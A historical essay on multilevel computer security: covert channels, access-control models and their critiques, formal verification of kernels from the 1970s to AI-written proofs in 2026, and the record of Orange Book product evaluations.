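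In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can observe. For example, many systems lock a file while someone is reading it, so that nobody can change it. Suppose a Trojan horse with access to top secret data and an uncleared user's program share an unclassified file and divide time into short intervals. In each interval, the Trojan horse opens the file for reading to send a 1, or leaves it alone to send a 0. The uncleared program then tries to write to the file, and records a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the write succeeds. Both programs follow the rules, which allow reading a less classified file and writing to a file at one's own level. The secret passes through the lock, which designers would not normally treat as an object with a label.

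A timing channel conveys a message through how long something takes. If only two programs are running, the Trojan horse can occupy the processor until an agreed clock time and then stop. The other program reads the clock as soon as it gets its turn. If they have agreed on 16 distinguishable stopping times, each turn conveys four bits. Other users' activity adds noise, but the sender can compensate by repeating or encoding the message.

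Designers could narrow such channels by giving each user a private imitation of the shared resource, but this often slowed the machine. A project to build a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that the practical aim was to reduce them to "acceptable bandwidths". The Orange Book took the same approach. Its guidance treats more than 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also says that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds.

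The risk at these rates depends on the length of the secret. The federal Data Encryption Standard used 56-bit keys. A whole key leaks in 56 seconds at 1 bit per second, and in a little over nine minutes at 1 bit every 10 seconds. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits and would take about 93 days at the faster rate. The guidance therefore offered useful protection for large files but little for keys, and a stolen key might let an enemy read many files.

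This work made security partly a matter of degree. A system either satisfied the model's rules or did not, but an evaluator assessing covert channels had to estimate how fast they could leak information and judge whether the site could tolerate that rate. Finding covert channels also became a technical specialty. At SRI International, a California research institute with grants from government agencies responsible for secure computing, Richard Feiertag developed an influential tool that traced how information could flow between the variables in a system's specification.

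### What the 1976 undecidability result proved

The table of permissions raises a different problem because it changes. A file's owner may let a colleague read the file, and the colleague may be able to pass that right on. Before granting a right, an owner might want to know who could eventually obtain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can always answer this question.

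Their model uses the same kind of table, with rights such as own or read in its cells. A system also has a fixed list of commands for changing the table. A command may first test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out basic operations, such as adding a right or creating a subject. One command might be "if this user owns the file, let that user read it". A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

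A leak in this sense may be perfectly proper, since any useful system lets people share files. To make the test meaningful, Harrison and colleagues suggested first removing from the table the owner and any other users the owner trusts not to pass the right on. Any leak still possible would then depend on someone the owner has no reason to trust.

The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It works as follows:

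1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each of these subjects owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject holds a right to itself that stands for the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that stands for the machine's internal state.
3. Each of the machine's possible moves becomes a command. If the machine should replace X with Y, move left and change from state q to state p, the command deletes the rights X and q from the current subject. It then gives that subject Y and gives p to the subject on its left.
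4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether this will happen, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues also showed that there is a single system for which no algorithm can decide the safety of every starting table.

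The result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. The paper compares the problem with deciding whether a grammar is ambiguous, which no general method can do, although people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. If commands cannot create new subjects or objects, safety becomes decidable, but an answer would probably take impractically long for large tables. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, although the paper describes such systems as too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the paper's argument about how hard that case is, and corrected the proof. The paper says its main result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to consider particular or restricted cases.

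Later writers often confuse this question with others. MacKenzie and Pottinger, for example, present the paper as an analysis of Lampson's confinement problem, which concerns information escaping from a service. Harrison and colleagues asked how rights spread through a table. A program that signals through a file lock gives nobody a new right, so their test would not detect the signal. The theorem also does not show that mandatory access control is hopeless, because as long as the labels stay fixed, no grant of discretionary rights can entitle an uncleared user to open a secret file.

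The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the paper. Its model came from earlier academic research on operating systems and has no classification levels. The paper cites Bell and LaPadula's 1973 report as an earlier attempt to prove results about protection. So university researchers knew about the military model by the mid-1970s, and at least some were already studying security mathematically under a different definition.

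### Does the theorem show that a system is secure?

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the authority of the Basic Security Theorem in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985). He replaced the \*-property with roughly its opposite, a rule that let a program write secret information into unclassified files. The resulting model was obviously insecure, but McLean proved the same theorem for it using the same induction. The theorem shows only that a condition, whatever it is, will continue to hold if no step breaks it.

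McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had not claimed more than this, and blamed later users of the theorem. Researchers had come to expect a version of the theorem with every new definition of security, and McLean thought the time spent on these proofs was wasted. This is one participant's complaint, but he could name examples, including a model he had published with two colleagues the year before. The complaint suggests that the official model influenced what researchers thought a respectable paper should contain, even when they were proposing alternatives to it.

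McLean's better-known example, System Z, first appeared on 22 June 1986 in an electronic digest called *Computer Security Forum*. MacKenzie and Pottinger date it to 1985, but McLean's 1985 paper contains only the reversed rule. System Z has only one kind of action. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, it downgrades every user and file to the lowest level, enters the necessary permission in the table and grants the request.

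Suppose an uncleared user asks to read a secret file. System Z makes every user and file unclassified, adds the permission to the access table, and opens the file. The simple security property and the \*-property hold because every level is now the same, and the discretionary property holds because the table contains the permission. If the starting state was secure, every later state is too, so the system satisfies the definition and the theorem while giving everyone access to everything. McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict changes between states as well as the states themselves.

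Some defenders replied that the model assumed "tranquility", the principle that the labels on objects do not change. McLean answered that this principle was missing from Bell and LaPadula's 1976 report, and that one of the report's rules for Multics violated it. A model that never allowed labels to change would also be too restrictive in practice, since offices declassify documents.

McLean's alternative definition did not allow one action to both change labels and grant access, which ruled out System Z. But McLean admitted that a program could still lower a file's label while nobody was using the file, then open it in a separate step. Defining a secure change proved nearly as hard as defining a secure state, and McLean began to doubt that one definition could serve every application.

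### Bell's reply

Bell accepted that McLean's System Z, with its downgrading rule, would satisfy the model's definition, but argued that this revealed no flaw. The model was deliberately limited to three aspects of the ordinary idea of security, and its reports had said there were others. Bell compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which was valuable even though it could not fully account for Mercury's orbit. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add a condition to the definition.

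The obvious addition was tranquility, and Bell pointed out that the first of the 1973 reports had included it. He distinguished a strong version, in which the labels on objects never change, from a weak one, in which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. Later versions of the model kept strong tranquility except for particular rules that changed labels, which followed the weak version.

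Bell also described a case where downgrading everything would be desirable. Forward observers, soldiers who watch the enemy from advanced positions, might carry a computer that they had to make harmless before capture. The computer would overwrite every secret file and then relabel the empty files as unclassified. Bell wrote that many systems approved for classified use already had such a function.

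The example is a good argument against banning label changes, but it also shows how little the three properties can establish about them. Bell noted that the model does not represent the overwriting. The observers' computer would therefore still satisfy the model if it relabelled its files without erasing them first. Developers and evaluators had to decide separately which downgrades were safe, and the proof depended on those decisions being right.

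Bell's defence works for a model that engineers use as a design aid and compare with their actual needs. It works less well for the Orange Book, which used such models as grounds for trust. McLean pointed to a statement in its 1983 edition that the \*-property is "sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks". System Z shows that this is false unless label changes are restricted in some way. Even with fixed labels, a Trojan horse could use a covert channel.

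### Noninterference as a rival definition

Meanwhile, SRI researchers Goguen and Meseguer (1982) had proposed a definition based on what users can observe. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, they said that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

The definition treats the computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands and shows each user some output. To test it, take any sequence w of commands from all users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible w and every user u in H:

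output to u after w = output to u after p(w)

For multilevel security, G contains everyone with clearance at or above some level, and H contains everyone below it. Users in H must then see exactly what they would have seen if users in G had never used the machine.

This definition catches the file-lock channel. Some of the uncleared program's attempts to write fail when the Trojan horse's commands are in the sequence but succeed when they are removed, so the outputs differ and the system fails the test. System Z also fails if G and H keep their original levels, because a low-level user can read what high-level users have written. But the test covers only effects that the modeller counts as output. It catches a timing channel if the output includes the clock time at which a program resumes, but not if the model leaves time out.

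Goguen and Meseguer also rejected the blanket exemption for trusted programs as unnecessarily dangerous. They wanted designers to state exactly how each such program could affect other users, and then verify that it kept to those limits. For this purpose they allowed conditional rules, such as one that a user could have no effect through a command unless an authorized person had granted permission to use it. Their approach did not address whether the system had correctly identified its users, whether someone could infer secrets from information they were allowed to see, or how to keep the system secure when components failed.

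Noninterference is hard to satisfy because almost any resource that users share can carry a signal. An unclassified user may get an error message when a secret job fills the disk, or notice a wait when one delays the printer. To remove every such effect, a designer must reserve separate resources for each level, even when they sit idle. Otherwise, the designer must write exceptions into the policy and justify them. Honeywell's LOCK project was the first to apply noninterference to a real system. Critics quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger complained that the approach "exacerbated the conflict between security and functionality".

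The new definition also had gaps. Its test deletes commands that high-level users enter, so it does not protect a secret that the machine generates without any such command. Researchers proposed extensions to protect high-level output, as well as broader and competing definitions. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* compares several of them and proposes another model. Much of this theory still concerned what people with low clearances could learn about the activity of people with high clearances.

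Noninterference could have supported a wider range of work. Goguen and Meseguer noted that it could also express an integrity requirement, such as a rule that certain commands must never alter what a particular user reads from a file. They complained that most computer security research ignored the settings in which people used systems, and wanted designers to begin by finding out what each organisation needed. The best-known attempt to do this for business, David Clark and David Wilson's integrity model of 1987, drew on accounting practice instead of extending either definition.

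## What happened when systems were built and proved

The first security kernel was small enough to make proof look practical. MITRE's demonstration version, for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. The government then paid for kernels and operating systems that people could use for real work. These projects tested whether engineers could build a useful system that met the official definition, and whether anyone could prove that it did.

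The early results were poor. *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a survey for the Naval Research Laboratory, covered more than 30 finished, current and planned systems. Developers had completed ten but had tried to verify only two, MITRE's kernel and part of a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Every serious penetration attempt Landwehr knew of had succeeded, although there was little information about attacks on the surveyed systems themselves.

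### PSOS, UCLA Secure Unix and Autodin II

SRI International began the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973, with NSA funding. The SRI team wanted to specify a complete operating system mathematically and prove that it was secure. It decided against a security kernel, because a kernel enforces one particular security model and is therefore inflexible. The team divided the system into a hierarchy of modules and wrote 400 pages of formal specifications for them. It then tried to prove that the most detailed specification agreed with a security model, essentially Bell–LaPadula plus a similar model for integrity.

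After seven years the team had done much of this work on the specification, but only some on the program. Its 1980 report suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", since someone might one day prove both the design and the code. A year later Landwehr called PSOS an interesting test case, "if it is built". PSOS is also evidence that a sponsor's definition only partly constrained researchers. The team adopted the military's model, but it also rejected the kernel and added integrity, even though NSA was funding the work.

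With ARPA funding, the UCLA researchers built a kernel that would let the Unix operating system run securely on a PDP-11. They concentrated on proving its lowest-level code instead of writing elaborate specifications. They verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and never finished, though they said they could have verified all of it with enough resources. Lipner notes that their system was not multilevel, so ARPA was willing to pay for kernel research that left out the military's central requirement.

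Automatic Digital Network II, or Autodin II, was meant to carry Defense Department data of several classification levels in daily use. In late 1976 the department chose a team led by Western Union, which had proposed a security kernel and formal verification. The losing team had proposed adding encryption to a network like the Arpanet, ARPA's existing research network.

The department's request for proposals had not adequately defined a kernel or said what formal specification and verification would involve. The parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". Researchers could use the term loosely, but a contractor and its customer had to agree on when the contractor had delivered a formal specification. Autodin II eventually gained its security certification, but by then it was two and a half years late. Officials also worried about its cost and whether it would survive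 an attack, and in 1982 the department cancelled it and revived the encryption proposal.

SDC, one of Western Union's partners, had trouble producing formal specifications. Clark Weissman, the designer of ADEPT-50, recalled that SDC's programmers could not understand them and treated them like code. The company then gave the job to skilled mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The programmers finished first, and had changed the program without updating the detailed design. The mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the finished code, so it could no longer guide the design.

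### Speed, and the Military Message Experiment

Even a kernel that had not been completely proved could make a computer too slow. In the usual design, a user's program sent its requests to software that imitated an ordinary operating system, which passed them on to the kernel. Landwehr reported that no system of this kind had yet been efficient enough for practical use. Ford Aerospace had hoped that its kernel-based version of Unix would run at about half the speed of the original, but it was far slower than that. SDC's kernel for IBM computers did reach about half the speed of the software it replaced.

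In the Military Message Experiment of the late 1970s, officers on the operations staff of the Commander-in-Chief, Pacific, used a message system designed for multilevel security. ARPA and the Navy paid for the experiment, and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman, and MIT developed the software. The system had a "pseudo-kernel" that was not formally specified or verified.

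Landwehr's table lists the system's performance as good enough for operational use. This is modest evidence that people could do their work on such a system, because the rating does not cover how the officers coped with its labels and restrictions. The system also ran in "system high" mode, where every user was cleared for the most secret material on it, so the experiment did not test the situation that had motivated multilevel security.

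The Naval Research Laboratory then planned its own message system, with a security model based on what a message system does. Landwehr, John McLean and another colleague published that model in 1984. Their choice suggests they found the general-purpose model a poor fit for military messages.

### SCOMP and Blacker

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was originally meant to connect users' terminals to the planned kernel version of Multics. When the Multics kernel project collapsed, ARPA and other agencies kept funding SCOMP, and Honeywell turned it into a minicomputer with its own security kernel, a Unix-like operating system, and hardware modified to support security. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside it had about another 10,000.

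To reach class A1, Honeywell had to show that SCOMP's formal specification agreed with its security model. The verification tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. In 1985 SCOMP became the first system to receive an A1 rating. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over a B3 rating. The company aimed for B3 and did no more formal work. The two classes require the same security functions, so Honeywell had in effect estimated that proof was worth very little to its customers.

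SDC had more success with Blacker, a set of devices for protecting the Defense Data Network. SDC began developing it in 1984 and had learned from its earlier failures. It taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the formal methods specialists on the programming tools. The specialists also checked the design documents and code, and found many problems early. They wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right level of detail. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

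The official model did not suit Blacker, a device for securing networks, very well. It is not always clear which parts of a network are subjects and which are objects, and the developers often had to go back to first principles. They also left communications security, which includes encryption, out of the formal proof. They had no working example of how to specify it formally, and they concluded that covering both computer security and communications security was beyond the state of the art and more than the highest rating, A1, required. Blacker earned that rating without a proof of its communications security functions.

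### The arithmetic of proof

Formal verification tools required constant expert guidance. Gypsy, one of the leading tools, came from Donald Good's group at the University of Texas. Researchers used it to verify the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of more than 4,000 lines, in one of the few early verification projects that were finished. Using that project as a benchmark, the verification specialists Young and McHugh estimated in 1987 that a highly trained person could verify two to six lines of code per working day, and that fewer than 200 people had the necessary skill.

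At that rate, one specialist would have needed between nine months and just over two years to prove MITRE's 1,000-instruction kernel. But kernels had grown. The one Digital Equipment Corporation was developing for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. Counting a statement as a line, the proof would have taken about 8,300 working days at six lines a day and 25,000 at two, or roughly 40 to 110 person-years at 225 working days a year. Even if all 200 specialists had worked on this one kernel without getting in each other's way, they would have needed two to seven months.

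This rough estimate comes from one smaller program and may be too low. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites a study of later verification projects, which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. The Anderson panel had wanted a mechanism small enough to analyze completely. European critics thought the Orange Book had made this harder, because its top classes required many functions as well as proof.

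### The dispute over proving designs

A developer could earn an A1 rating without proving that the code matched the specification. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created the theorem prover behind SRI's early work, attacked this compromise in 1985. They argued that nobody should trust a program until someone has shown that it implements the verified design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specifications. They called this practice a "travesty of mathematical proof", and the government was paying for several such projects.

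Peter Neumann of SRI, who had worked on PSOS, thought proving everything was unrealistic. By the time evaluators had finished with a system, its vendor would be three or four versions ahead. Neumann also argued that code proofs "were absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought the work's purpose was to find flaws, and that researchers would find the most important ones soonest by examining the design.

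SDC's early projects support Boyer and Moore's view, because the code drifted from the design while the mathematicians were still working on the design. Blacker shows that a company could reduce this risk without a code proof by having the same people read both the design and the code. McLean's System Z supports Neumann's view, because even a perfect proof of its code would only have shown that it gave everyone access to everything. The two sides were worried about different mistakes, and an A1 proof protected directly only against mistakes in the design. Landwehr had found no useful way to measure one system's security against another's, so buyers could not easily check whether proving the design made a practical difference.

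### Endorsed tools and export controls

A developer seeking an A1 rating had to use one of the three verification tools that the evaluation centre had endorsed: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology and SDC's Formal Development Methodology. Agencies interested in computer security had helped pay for the tools' development, and the endorsement gave companies a reason to use them.

Endorsement also had drawbacks. The centre ran its tools on Multics, so developers had to spend considerable effort converting each endorsed tool to that system, while other users were moving from large shared machines to individual workstations. The government also put endorsed tools under export control. It classed some automated theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment, which limited who could see or use them.

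Stephen Walker, whose initiative had made verification its main technical priority, complained bitterly to NSA's management that the conversions had used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology. He compared the tools to oak trees overgrown by vines and said important technologies were "being killed by the very guys" who should have promoted them.

Walker had argued for openness and against NSA's habits since the late 1970s, so he was not neutral. But the conversions and export controls were real, and design verification was no more common in the mid-1990s than ten years earlier. Weak demand for A1 products would also have held the tools back. The controls probably did some damage, but the evidence does not show how much.

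### Was the investment wasted or early?

Industry made little use of formal methods in the 1990s. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites three reasons that researchers gave in 1997: extra development cost, difficult mathematics and inadequate tools. Research continued, and some of it had clear links to the earlier projects. In 1989 Moore and others verified a simplified computer, from its processor through a compiler and a small kernel to its applications.

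In 2009 a research team completed the kind of proof that UCLA had attempted. The team proved that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C agreed with an abstract description of what the kernel should do. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof has since grown to well over a million lines and covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

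The seL4 team verified no more lines of code per day than teams had in the 1980s. It spent twenty person-years on 8,700 lines, or about two lines per person per working day, which is the bottom of Young and McHugh's range. But it proved much more about each line, and it kept the kernel small. Changes still took a lot of work, as three critics of verification, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, had predicted in 1979. When the team added one feature, it spent about a person-year re-verifying the kernel.

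The Defense Department returned to the subject with the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by DARPA (formerly ARPA). In 2015 the programme used seL4 in a small drone, which withstood attacks by a team of testers. It also used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter, where the proofs showed that untrusted components could not interfere with critical ones. In an aircraft the main worry is that an intruder will take control, so integrity matters at least as much as secrecy.

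Other projects had little to do with classified data:

- **CompCert** is a compiler from the French research institute INRIA. It took about three person-years. In 2011 researchers reported testing several compilers with random programs and finding hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones. They found only a handful in CompCert, all in parts that nobody had verified.
- **iFACTS**, an air traffic control system in Britain, has 250,000 lines of code. Its developers proved, among other things, that it would not crash from certain kinds of error. They used a restricted programming language that made most of the proofs automatic.
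- **Project Everest** produced verified encryption code that is now in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel.
- **Amazon Web Services** replaced the software that decides who may use its customers' resources with a verified version in 2024. The new version handles more than a billion requests per second and answers three times as fast as the old one.

The National Academies found that such projects usually involved small, heavily used programs whose failure would be serious, because only these justified the cost. Most of the specialists had doctorates in the field or were working towards them. At Amazon and Microsoft, advocates won over managers by offering benefits besides assurance, such as speed. Honeywell had learned decades earlier that assurance alone was hard to sell.

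Experts now also promise less than Roger Schell did with his "penetration-proof" kernel. In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, compares security to locking a house. In her view, nobody needs a house that is impossible to enter, but most software today has its doors and windows open. Byron Cook of Amazon adds that every proof rests on assumptions, such as that the processor works correctly.

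The early sponsors were right that engineers would eventually be able to prove a useful kernel correct, but they expected it decades too soon. They spent some of their money on systems that nobody used and on porting tools to a computer that was in decline. They also deserve only part of the credit for what followed, because CompCert and the language behind iFACTS came from European researchers working on other problems.

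### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, verification mainly required experts' time to write the proofs. As late as 2025, AI could do only part of this work. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38 percent of a sample of theorems about a verified file system. Donaldson, who had largely given up formal methods because they did not scale, noticed a sharp improvement with the models of late 2025. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that ordinary AI coding agents outperformed systems designed for writing proofs.

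AI suits this work because its proofs can be checked without trusting it. An agent proposes a proof, and a conventional program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. A mistake by the agent wastes time, but it cannot make an invalid proof pass if the checker works correctly.

The most direct comparison with the 1970s is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6's 6,657 lines in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. They designed the overall approach and wrote about 6,000 prompts, and AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of specification and proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented computers to run the checks.

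The proof applies to the machine instructions that the computer runs, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It covers several processors working at once, interruptions from devices, and sudden loss of power. The designers of xv6 had not planned for verification, and the National Academies had warned in 2025 that formal methods work best on software designed with proof in mind. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that could have made the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after starting a new one.

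The project also weakens the old objection that software changes too quickly for proofs to keep up. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and the typical update took an agent 35 minutes. Most of these changes were minor, so they are not directly comparable with the new feature that took the seL4 team a person-year. But the slowest update, which involved a change to the specification, took only about 12 hours.

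| System | Code verified | Human effort | Lines per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface, 1980s | Over 4,000 lines | No total given | 2–6 |
| CompCert, 2005 | About 6,000 lines | About 3 person-years | About 9 |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines | About 20 person-years | About 2 |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines | 2 people for 102 days | About 33 |

The rates in the last column are based on 225 working days a year for CompCert and seL4, but on every calendar day for xv6. The projects used different languages and proved different things, so only large differences between their rates are meaningful. The xv6 rate is about 17 times that of seL4.

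Other reports support this. Theorem Labs reports in *lf-lean* that AI translated all 1,276 formal statements in a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human work, and estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years. Industry is also using proof more. The developers of the proof assistant Lean (2026) report that Microsoft is rewriting its core encryption library and verifying the code in the form its engineers wrote. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying teams to build security-critical software with AI-written proofs.

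A proof checker cannot check whether people chose the right statement to prove, or whether that statement covers the whole program. *log who watches the watchers* tested lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had proved correct, by having another agent attack it. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs. Overnight, the agent ran the library about 106 million times on test inputs. Infosec Decoded's *Formally Verified Code* (2026) reports that the agent found two bugs, both in code that the proof did not cover.

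The xv6 proof shows that users cannot corrupt the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove noninterference, so the proof does not rule out one program leaking data to another. That gap would have mattered greatly to the Air Force in 1972.

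## What the record of evaluated products shows

The Orange Book was written in the expectation that companies would submit their existing products at class C2, quickly add labels to reach B1, and then begin the "real work", as Lipner puts it, of building systems for B2 and above. Few companies began that work. NSA's evaluation centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which 61 were at B1 or below and only four were at A1.

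| Class | To the end of 1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

There were fewer than 76 products, because several vendors submitted new versions. A few entries are databases or network components, not operating systems.

Lipner found no new projects aimed at B2 or above after 1990, although 12 of the 15 evaluations at those classes came then. The late evaluations are therefore weak evidence that the expected climb had begun. New versions of Honeywell's SCOMP went through several more evaluations, and Blacker, rated in 1991, had been in development since 1984. Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company founded by Stephen Walker, took Secure Xenix through B2 twice. IBM had built that system for personal computers in the mid-1980s,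 then gave it to Walker's company instead of continuing to market it.

### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s the centre had rated few products of any kind. It adopted the slogan "C2 by '92" for the 1987 requirement that agencies use C2 systems for national security information, and hoped this guaranteed demand would persuade more vendors to submit products.

Lipner thinks the policy worked, and the totals did rise sharply. But the centre completed only ten evaluations in 1991 and 1992, and the surge came in 1994 and 1995, with 28. An evaluation could take two or three years, which may explain the delay. It is harder to explain why B1 evaluations grew faster than C2 evaluations when the policy asked only for C2, though repeat evaluations account for part of the B1 increase. Agencies could comply with little effort. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so a government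 office would have had trouble buying one that had not been evaluated.

The slogan also marked a retreat from mandatory access control. The centre had assumed that businesses would want it, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not need it and would not use it. Lipner suspects that the centre's leaders had also come to accept the Bell–LaPadula model's practical limits. He takes the Military Message Experiment as proof that a message system based on the model was almost unusable. Landwehr had rated the system more favourably, but only for its performance.

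### How the criteria grew in use

IBM's RACF, which added access controls to the company's mainframe operating system, was one of the first products to complete an evaluation. An early draft of the criteria had named it as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1, the only C1 rating in the record. The reason isn't in the surviving documents, but people at the time attributed the rating to object reuse, the requirement that a new file must not contain leftover data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the old data would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, did clear it and received a C2 rating at about the same time.

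IBM could have foreseen that result by reading the Orange Book, but other disputes arose from ambiguous wording in the book. C2 required discretionary access control over "named objects", with files and programs as examples. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but the evaluators, who came from the government and from research corporations such as MITRE, had to decide whether the phrase also covered the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. If it did, the vendor had to add access controls and audit records for those channels. Evaluators and vendors also argued over whether a product could contain any uncontrolled objects, and how far login and auditing should apply to operators who could walk up to the machine.

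They argued many of these points in an online forum that the centre opened in 1985 on its Multics system. The forum collected more than 2,500 entries over 15 years. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The centre later set up a formal process for interpreting the criteria, which vendors found opaque and one-sided. A former employee of one vendor told Lipner that evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a product did not work as they thought it should. That vendor's system controlled access in an unusual way, and the evaluators made the company build a tool that reported users' rights in a form the evaluators could follow.

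Documentation requirements also grew. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required guides for users and administrators, test records and a brief account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much fuller design documents because they said they could not otherwise understand the products. Their concern was reasonable, since commercial documentation was often patchy or out of date. But vendors responded by hiring people to write documents for the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers did not use them. This is some of the clearest evidence that ratings changed how companies spent money, and it shows that much of the change came from evaluators' practice rather than the official text.

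### A strong system without a market

The security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. A site could run each classification level in its own virtual machine and rely on the kernel to keep them apart. Digital conceived the project in 1981 and aimed for A1. A feasibility study was favourable in 1982, and a research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989.

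In their published account, the developers said that the field test was highly successful and that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. They also admitted that the formal specification work was never as well integrated with the programming as they wanted. They had not finished the top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. A1 required such a specification, so their confidence depended partly on unfinished work.

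By 1989 the VAX model the kernel was designed for was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, a standard way of linking computers in a building, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Digital had plans to address these problems, but its managers were not convinced that sales would ever cover the cost. US export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

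Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. He said that this was a better business decision than selling an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Nobody can know who was right, because Digital never sold the kernel, but Honeywell's poor sales of SCOMP make Lipner's estimate credible. The cancellation does not show that the engineering was poor. More than 20 years later, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew lessons from the project on access control, layering, minimization and verification.

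Other high-security products also took so long to develop and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Government buyers often announced strict security requirements, then waived them and bought something cheaper and newer. Sales stayed low, which kept prices high. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering, describes this as the opposite of what the Defense Department had wanted. The department had blamed high prices on small markets and hoped a common standard would enlarge them.

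### The 1991 critique of bundled criteria

The Orange Book deliberately tied security functions to assurance, to give ordinary programme managers a scale they could use without knowing what went into a B2 product. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a study by an expert committee, accepted that bundled criteria had other advantages. Evaluators became faster after seeing several products of the same class. Vendors could spread their costs over more customers if everyone asked for one of a few ratings. A fixed list also kept inexperienced buyers from choosing poor combinations, such as elaborate access controls without an audit log.

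The committee nevertheless wanted looser criteria, because it thought the ratings largely determined what buyers requested and therefore what vendors built. A company that added the integrity controls from Clark and Wilson's model for business would get no credit for them, and a product designed entirely around that model might not qualify for a rating at all. Honeywell's LOCK project aimed for more security than was required for A1, the highest rating. The committee thought that arguably nobody would have developed LOCK without government money, because there was no official way for vendors to prove the extra security or for buyers to request it.

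The evaluation centre replied that integrity and availability were still research topics, because nobody had formal models of them. The committee pointed out that the Orange Book required no formal model below B2, and that most rated systems in commercial use were below B2. The centre's argument might have justified leaving integrity out of the upper classes, but not out of C2.

Networks were a more immediate problem. The committee wrote that none of the computers the centre had rated had been evaluated with network software, although many customers would connect them to networks. Connecting them voided the rating and added unexamined software on which security depended. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that even in the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled. Customers also applied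 the ratings beyond their purpose, for example by saying that a whole network of computers from different makers needed to be "B1".

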